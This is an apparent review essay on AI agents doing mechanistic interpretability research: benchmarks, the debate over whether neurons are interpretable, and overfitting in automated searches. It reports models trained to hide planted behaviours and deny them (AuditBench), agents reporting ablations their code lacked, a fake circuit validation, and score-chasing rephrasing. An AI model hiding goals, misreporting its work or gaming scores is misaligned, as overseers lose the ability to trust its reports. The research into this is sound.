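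Both systems grouped the heads better than chance but usually worse than people had. Again, the agent had no consistent advantage. Results varied a lot between runs, and on acronyms the best run of each system had a silhouette score of 0.30, well above that of the published groups. A researcher could therefore use the score to help choose among several runs.

The team acknowledges that this measure is limited. It rates the groups but not their descriptions, so an agent that put all the name movers together and called them "date heads" would score just as well as one that labeled them correctly. Backup heads could also distort it, because if they compensate for a swap, the output barely changes and two heads with different functions look alike. In Pythia-160M, groupings with higher silhouette scores matched the published groups no better than groupings with lower scores.

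### Networks with a known answer

Another solution is to use networks that people designed, so that their workings are already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 such networks. Each began as a short program, which a compiler turned into a transformer. Earlier researchers had retrained these transformers to make their weights more like those of ordinary models, while keeping each step of the program in a known component.

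One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the network, a layer of neurons detects each "x" and an attention head averages the results. An agent sees some inputs and outputs and a list of the components. It must give each component one of five labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", describe what the component does, and say what the whole network computes. The team left out indirect object identification because agents might remember it.

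Their own agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the hypothesis fails, it tries again, up to three times. The team ran it with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components with the right label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
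| Networks whose task it identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are easier to get right than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best models scored only about 0.6 on them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions, including their own, but the team used the lower of their two scores, and these scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

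The three stronger models rarely proposed hypotheses that their observations didn't support, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis. When the team removed the testing stage, these three models still got most of their right answers, though the share of tasks they identified fell by 3 to 14 percentage points.

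The team also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on the same Claude model but could choose its own approach. Claude Code identified the task exactly as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed activity, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. This is direct evidence for Haklay and colleagues' point about scores that ignore the research process, because it shows that an agent can get full marks for naming a network's task without doing any interpretability.

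Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They worked out the roles of the circuit's ten components themselves, and three people rated the agents' descriptions. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right. Gemini, which had the best descriptions on the designed networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often assumed that a component mattered if its activity correlated with the answer, but some of these components had little effect when the team intervened on them. One circuit is a small sample, but such a large reversal is a reason not to choose an agent by its results on designed networks alone.

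### Finding one feature among 131,072

When an agent explains a component, someone else has already chosen what it should study. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the right feature themselves. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, cats or descriptions of clinical symptoms, the agent had to find the one SAE feature that best represents it. Each search covered the 131,072 features of one layer of Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

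The agent writes texts, sends them to a tool, and gets back the features they activate most. It can also measure chosen features on new texts. Once it submits a feature, the team uses texts the agent hasn't seen to compare it with a reference feature that people had chosen. Each feature gets three scores.

The first, rank, measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all the other features in the layer:

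rank score = 100 × 2 × (reference's rank) / (agent's rank + reference's rank)

If the reference is on average the 5th most active feature on texts about the concept, and the agent's feature is the 20th, the score is 100 × 10 / 25 = 40. The reference always scores 100.

Selectivity measures whether the feature is more active on texts that match the concept than on other texts. Some of the other texts are deliberately confusing, such as an English text about Portuguese. A score of 100 means the feature separates the two groups perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

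To compute the steering score, the team steers the model with the feature while it answers ordinary prompts. GPT-4o then rates how strongly each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The score is how far this rating exceeds the higher of two control ratings, as a percentage of the maximum rating of 4. One control is the model without steering, and the other is the model with a random direction added.

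| Score | Best agent | Its result | Reference features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 100 |
| Selectivity | Kimi K3 | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | Grok 4.6 | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Average of all three | Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 85.56 |

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored within a point of each other. Their order means little, since an agent's average could vary by two points between runs. The agents came close to the reference on selectivity but were far behind on steering, where the best agent raised the rating by about 1.3 points out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the reference.

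Tan and colleagues treat the steering result as a weakness in the agents' ability to find features that affect the model. This is only partly fair, because the search tool showed the agents how active each feature was but didn't let them steer with it. They had to submit a feature without testing the effect the team would score, while some of the reference features came from a public collection of features for steering. A fairer comparison would let the agents steer before they choose.

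The overall score can also penalize a feature for being weakly active, even when it steers the model at least as well as the reference. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference (88.8 against 85.0). But because it was only weakly active, its rank score was 3.97 and its average was 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the reference.

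The misread measurements are stronger evidence against the agents. In its own search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Portuguese sentence and, as a sensible control, an English translation. Its candidate feature activated more on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but it submitted the feature anyway and scored 0 on steering. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested a medical history that contained no symptoms. The feature's activation was 70.25, which suggests that it responds to the format of medical documents, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report.

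The same agents could also reason well. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw activations of 44.00 and 24.54, and rejected the feature because it was detecting the letters "cat". Running more tests wasn't enough to do well. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 texts per concept and averaged 57.28 overall, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 per concept and came first.

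### Why did human experts score lowest?

In a 2026 comparison of ways to describe SAE features, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported scores of 58% for human experts, 82% for an agent and 84% for Delphi, a fixed pipeline similar to the one OpenAI used to describe neurons. The experts' score comes from one test and the other two are averages over three, so the scores are not quite comparable, though they seem to show that people are bad at this.

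| Descriptions written by | Picking sentences | Picking words | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

In the first test, a language model reads the description and judges which sentences activate the feature. In the second, it judges which marked words activate it. (On the third test, all three sets of descriptions scored within two points of each other.) The experts' descriptions still came last and were the best for only one of the 27 features.

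The scores measure how well one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, can use a description to sort texts, and accurate descriptions can score badly. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on sentences. The human description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Another feature helps the model being studied predict that the next word will relate to applications. An expert worked this out, but the resulting description scored 55%, while Delphi's covered only the texts before the prediction and scored 85.5%. Experts who looked beyond the strongest activations found that the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, were much messier. They included these complications in their descriptions, and Haiku had trouble applying them.

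High scores didn't guarantee good descriptions either. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's descriptions by hand and rejected 19, mostly because they were too broad or too narrow, or because they missed that the feature was about the model's next word.

The agent had tools for steering and for testing its hypotheses, which Delphi lacks. But it could see its score, and using the tools did little to raise that score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its description 45 times, trying for a 2% gain. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed the features that predict the next word. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's.

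In Parkhamchuk and Payne's results, a short script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached a ceiling. The two researchers see the experts' low scores as weak evidence that no method can score much higher, because many SAE features may have no clean description. More likely, the experts scored low because they were writing for a different purpose. They wanted descriptions that cover edge cases and effects on the output. To find out whose descriptions are better, someone would also have to test them on weak activations and on the results of steering.

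### Do tools for looking inside help an agent?

People who audit a model for safety can talk to it, so interpretability tools are worth using in their work only if an agent with the tools learns more than one without them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or opposing laws on AI. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded if at least one guess was right.

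The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only use ordinary chat with the model under investigation. Its best tool, which did not examine the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another language model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, where its output was more likely to reveal what the agent was looking for.

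Tools that read or change a model's activations, including SAEs and steering, helped the agent with some models. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse.

In one case, SAE features about AI regulation led the agent to ask about policy, and it found the model's hidden opposition to AI laws in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. In another, the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent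 gap, meaning that even when a tool produces the right evidence, the agent can leave it unused, get lost in irrelevant results, or fail to form the right hypothesis.

These models are unusual because someone planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers returned by the function randomNum(max, min) in a short program. The input names caused most of these errors, since Gemma 3 made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the team renamed the inputs a and b.

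The team automatically collected many such cases and turned them into questions. For each question, an agent read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. The team determined the right answer by running the changed prompt. Some agents could also call one of three tools up to five times. One tool listed active SAE features, and the other two used language models trained to describe activations in words or answer questions about them.

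None of the three tools improved the predictions. This was true for two models under study and for agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. The tools did change the agents' answers, but they misled the agents about as much as they helped.

The descriptions of activations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. For changes that did affect the behaviour, only 0.6% of the descriptions stated that one caused the other. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because training leaves traces unrelated to the prompt, so an agent can look for anything unusual. With the randomNum mistake, nothing is unusual. The names are visible in the prompt, and the agent has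 to work out that they matter.

Barez and colleagues cite the study by Karvonen and colleagues when they write that current mechanistic tools bring interpretability agents no clear gains, but this claim is broader than the evidence. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. They excluded activation patching and steering because an agent that can intervene could nearly run the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. The study therefore doesn't test the methods that most circuit research relies on, and Sheshadri and colleagues did find gains on some models.

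An agent can also do well on this test by reading the conversation carefully, which leaves less for a tool to add. *Pando* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. The researchers train a model to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule about ten named pieces of information. Every agent sees the same ten random examples of the model's decisions, and some also see a tool's output for those examples. All the agents then predict the model's decisions in new cases. If the ten examples aren't enough to work out the rule, a tool can improve an agent's predictions only if its output reveals something about the rule.

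### Would stronger models do better?

In three of these studies, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. Tan and colleagues tested much newer models in September 2026, but developers have released stronger ones since. The studies used different tasks, so their scores don't show how quickly agents are improving.

There are some signs that general ability helps. In Tan and colleagues' test, models that ranked higher on a broad index of AI capability also tended to find better features (rank correlation 0.80). Better models should also avoid some of the failures in the other studies. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's code didn't run in Khan and colleagues' experiments, mostly because of ordinary programming mistakes, which simpler tools would also reduce. There is less reason to expect a stronger agent alone to benefit more from tools that read activations, since three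 different models gained nothing from them and the tools' reports rarely contained the causal link.

Agents' scores on published circuits will probably rise even if the agents get no better at research. Each new model is trained on more recent text, which includes more papers about circuits and now also papers that discuss what earlier agents got wrong. Khan and colleagues can avoid this problem by writing new programs and compiling them into new networks, and Karvonen and colleagues can avoid it by collecting new conversations, because a model can't have memorised the results of experiments on new material.

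## What does examining a whole network show that chosen examples do not?

An agent can test a description of one neuron in a few minutes, so researchers can now examine neurons that nobody would have picked. A striking neuron shows that something can happen in a network, but not how often it happens. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that a few striking examples had misled the field for years, and that most neurons are understandable with better tools. Cammarata helped find some of those examples at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He calls his view a working hypothesis and wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with experiments "at agentic scale".

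### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example, in the image classifier with the curve detectors, InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. In a simplified version, each concept gets its own pair of neurons, so four neurons, which form six pairs, could represent six concepts. Cat faces might activate neurons 1 and 2, and cars neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 would then respond to both, but a later layer could distinguish them by which other neuron was active. A picture containing a cat and a car would activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, so the later layer could also wrongly detect the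 concept assigned to neurons 2 and 3. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. In return, the network can represent many more concepts, since 480 neurons form 114,960 pairs.

If networks work like this, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, because many other arrangements would have worked just as well. Researchers would learn little about how the network organises its concepts from a description of neuron 1. They would have to untangle the concepts before they could study the network, which is why so many of them turned to SAEs.

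Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the examples, and that the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, lists other things that activate it, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes, and jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Earlier researchers had relied on synthetic images, which a program adjusts until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images, which made the neuron seem to detect animals.

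The other example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which a car can also be. This was the only such circuit the two researchers published and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no others published since.

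One circuit was weak evidence for a claim about how networks in general store information. But the new interpretations are also about single examples, and someone looking for a V can find one in many pictures. The flames and water jets are useful evidence because they have little in common with cats and cars besides the V. The evidence for superposition also never depended on these two cases alone. Elhage and colleagues had produced it in small artificial networks, so it can happen, but it is still unclear how much of it happens in ordinary ones.

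### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the letters and the phrase would call the neuron polysemantic.

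A network with too few neurons should pack unrelated concepts together if superposition is right, whereas under recursive generalization each neuron should cover a broader category, such as all cars instead of one kind of car. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. One of the ten neurons now detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered round shapes.

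This test is weaker than it looks, because superposition is supposed to work for features that seldom occur together, and curves appear in most photographs. Cammarata's other experiment is more relevant. He trained improved versions of the whole network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones responded more broadly, but not to arbitrary mixtures of features. Still, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has far fewer rare features to store than a language model does.

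Recursive generalization is also hard to refute, because a long enough chain can connect almost anything. Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Training checkpoints can help test such a chain by showing whether the neuron responded to "iy" before "diy". Researchers could also mix the texts that activate two randomly chosen neurons, present them to a judge as coming from one neuron, and count how often the judge finds a connection.

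### What counts as one job?

The essay's best-known number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata sets it beside much gloomier results from 2023:

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| A one-layer language model (Anthropic, 2023) | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2023) | About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable |
| InceptionV1, last layer, improved design | 99–100% of neurons are easy to interpret |
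| Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The improved InceptionV1 has the same size and training data as the original. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), another Chinese report, says the changes include residual connections, which let each layer add its output to a running total, as in GPT-2. Cammarata argues that the old design kept the deep layers from learning properly, and that engineers who fixed this to improve performance accidentally made the neurons clearer too.

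The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress because the studies used different networks, tools and standards, as DeepTech points out. Even within the 2023 project, the share depended on the threshold, and the most generous measure gave 1.7%.

The 90% figure is also a percentage of poles rather than neurons. A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or a negative value, so it can add its fixed pattern to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata judges these two directions, or poles, separately. A neuron that responded positively to ships and negatively to tax law would therefore count as two poles with one job each, although most people would call it polysemantic.

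In a footnote, Cammarata says that the share depends on what the judge counts as one thing and how far they look into weak activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone could call this one job or several. When he examined smaller sets of neurons more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He had removed the overall score from a draft, but put it back because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

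The answer can also change when researchers look at how a neuron affects the output. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron is active on texts about two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases the neuron raises the score of "John", an effect that an existing automatic description of the neuron did not mention.

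Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result from outside Goodfire supports Cammarata, but it uses a different definition of a neuron's job. The "John" neuron, for example, is polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but not if judged by its contribution to the output.

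### Testing descriptions of random neurons

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by testing whether a description predicts which texts activate a neuron. DeepTech reports a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. For each one, an agent used the existing description to write texts that should activate the neuron and texts with a similar meaning that shouldn't. Among the descriptions that the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. If the two sets were the same size, about 87% of the texts that strongly activated a neuron would be ones meant to activate it.

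The main advantage over famous examples is that the neurons are chosen at random. For a share near 90%, a random sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, whereas even a thousand hand-picked neurons couldn't be used to estimate the share. Researchers still have to decide what counts as one job, but random sampling stops them from choosing only the neurons that suit their theory.

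The technical paper promised in the essay followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes", rather than asking whether the texts that activate the neuron look alike. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

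This is an improvement because two uses can count as the same only if the network processes them similarly, regardless of how alike the texts seem to a person. Someone still has to decide how similar the processing must be. Claiming "most" is also more cautious than claiming 90%.

Tigges and colleagues then tested descriptions that agents had written. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. But this is easy for a neuron about Colorado, since few random passages mention it. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its activity with values that a language model had simulated from the description alone. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more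 strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

The results may not hold for unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour in new situations, so researchers should test descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests testing whether a description predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Karvonen and colleagues' agents did not show this benefit from the tools they tried, though none of those tools used neurons.

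### A smaller share of more neurons

The strongest activations are the easiest to describe, so it matters how much the network depends on the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons are grouped into experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

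An outside group repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In the four families of ordinary models (those without experts), inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs for each token still rose about twentyfold:

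| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one label per second, it would take about 79 hours to read the labels of all the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. The labels may still all be accurate, but calling them "clean" is less reassuring when there are so many to read.

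Tigges and colleagues also left alone one expert that handles every token, and did not count it when they reported that the model keeps 7.8% of its active neurons. With that expert included, the figure is about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. If a router sends mostly one kind of token to an expert, a neuron there can look specialised because it receives little else. The group hasn't checked this in the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends less on which token it is.

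The group plans to test the 90% claim itself with a separate labelling study. Until someone does, it remains an estimate from Goodfire.

### Labelled neurons and explained computation

The essay drew both excitement and irritation. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Christopher Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside leading models, and thought the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

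Potts's criticism was fair when the only evidence about large language models was a preliminary audit, but the November paper answers part of it. Hilton's criticism, by contrast, could be right even if all of Goodfire's labels are accurate.

Nearly every transistor in the MOS 6502 chip is a switch that turns on or off depending on the voltage at one of its terminals. Knowing this doesn't explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong. An explanation would have to describe how the switches form circuits, what those circuits calculate, and how the program uses the results. A neuron's label is more informative than "switch", but it also leaves out how the neurons work together.

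Small errors in the labels add up too. Suppose an answer depends on 100 neurons, and each neuron's label has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 labels are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Requiring every label to be right is too strict, since an explanation can still hold if a minor neuron is mislabeled. But the example shows that an explanation that depends on many labels can be unreliable even when each label is probably right.

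A survey of neurons also omits a network's other components. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification consists entirely of attention heads, so a perfect label for every neuron in GPT-2 small would not explain the circuit's name mover heads. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes neurons as already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need parameter decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream.

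There is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a network is understood, so Hilton's 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing". One way to get a real number would be to simulate all the neurons from their descriptions at once, then find the smallest ordinary model that predicts text equally well. If a model with a ten-thousandth of the weights did as well, the descriptions would have captured very little of what the original network does. We can't infer the result from the repair of 73% of the damage caused by one missing neuron, because every other neuron in that test was still the real one.

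Goodfire has started to study how neurons combine. Agents examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs, which show how neurons influence each other and the output on particular prompts. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because researchers can use the neurons they understand to interpret the ones connected to them. According to Newsroom America, he also concedes that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

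Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret each one even when no single neuron holds the answer.

Labels can be useful without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and effects on the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

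For safety, though, the share of neurons that people understand may be the wrong thing to measure. If one neuron in 10,000 played a part in deception, a random sample of 200 would miss all such neurons 98% of the time. Labelling every neuron would avoid that problem, but in a model with a million neurons (two million poles), the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands would number 40,000–80,000, and researchers would have to judge which of them to worry about.

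## Does automation remove the errors or multiply them?

At ten minutes each, examining two million neuron poles would take one person about 170 years of full-time work, so only software can examine a network on that scale. In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of its experiments need only a model and a computer, and an agent can test many causal claims directly, for example by ablating a component. The agent changes only the numbers it chose and can repeat the experiment with almost no effort.

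Chenhao Tan thought agents could already run the experiments, and the bottleneck had become reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. One agent was supposed to validate a circuit, but its code only checked whether each component appeared in a list from its instructions. Other agents reported ablations that their code didn't contain.

### The best of a thousand attempts

An agent can also mislead people without doing anything wrong, by trying many things and keeping the best. Suppose it creates 1,000 variants of a probe, each of which would classify 80% of texts correctly in the long run. The agent tests them on 6,400 texts, so luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Most variants score between 79% and 81%, and the agent keeps the one with the highest score.

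| Variants tried | Expected luck of the best one (standard deviations) | Its expected score | Its true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 80.8% | 80% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.3% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 81.6% | 80% |

The agent will report a gain of about 1.6 points that doesn't exist. This is the multiple-testing problem again, with scores in place of p-values. (Variants tested on the same texts share some of their luck, which makes the effect smaller.)

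Scoring the winner on 6,400 new texts corrects the inflated score. The winner's luck on the old texts doesn't carry over, so its expected score is 80% again. This works only if the agent doesn't use the new result to continue the search. If it rejects the winner and tests the runner-up on the same new texts, those texts have become part of the selection.

The illusion grows slowly with the number of variants tried and in direct proportion to the noise. Going from 10 variants to 1,000 roughly doubles it. Testing on four times as many texts halves the noise, and therefore halves the illusion.

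In a real search, some variants are better than others. If their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score among 1,000 variants will be about 2.3 points above the average. About half of that logged gain will be real, so the search will still have found a better-than-average variant.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tested them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions in the set, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of the new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting. Comparing the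 first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

A similar pattern appears in *Athanor* (2026), which describes agents that improve a language model after its initial training. Twenty-three versions of the model had scores from more than one random seed. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If the first score were equally likely to fall above or below that average, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in 700 tries. The likely reason is that the agents mostly re-tested versions that had scored well the first time.

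There is also good evidence that automated research can avoid this problem. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude searched for better models on eight machine-learning tasks. It saw each model's validation score but not the validation examples. A second copy of Claude then received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, and largely matched the first copy's results. A description that short can hold little information about particular validation examples, so most of the gain must have been real.

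The result changed when the team gave Claude the validation examples and told it to maximise the score by any means. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gaps disappeared when another copy of Claude had to work from a short description.

The two studies are compatible. Bertran and colleagues' validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, while Hu and Tang's worst results came from 16. Interpretability experiments can use samples nearly as small as Hu and Tang's. InterpAgent, for example, chooses between descriptions of a feature using 24 prompts each.

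### Claude works on sparse autoencoders

A 2026 post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, describes an experiment by a researcher who goes by chanind. In each round of a loop, Claude Opus 4.6 chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. The experiment tested the SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features. The benchmark's main score, F1, measures how closely an SAE feature's activity matches the presence of a true feature, where 1 is a perfect match.

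The best existing design scored 0.88. Claude reached 0.95 overnight, and 0.97 after another day with occasional hints. The 0.97 equalled the score of probes trained on the right answers. The similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. An ordinary SAE calculates the amount of each feature in a single step. Claude's version also compares the rebuilt activation with the original, then corrects the amounts. Many of the other ideas came from the researcher's hints or existing code. Claude was also overconfident. In one round, it reported that an idea didn't work when a bug had kept the code from testing it.

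A commenter objected that many reported gains from automated research are probably noise, because AIs can try far more ideas than people can. The commenter gave the example of a well-known automated search for better ways to train language models, in which the last improvement was a change of random seed. The commenter had also seen the problem while co-authoring a paper on automated probe design.

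In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful programs so far, to try about 2,500 designs. Validation error fell sharply early in the search, which the team attributes to "climbing randomness", since some random seeds happened to score well. The designs also improved on separate test data, but less than the search had suggested. The weighted test error was 3.53% for an ordinary probe of the type AlphaEvolve started from, and 2.53% for its best design. The team's own designs did about equally well.

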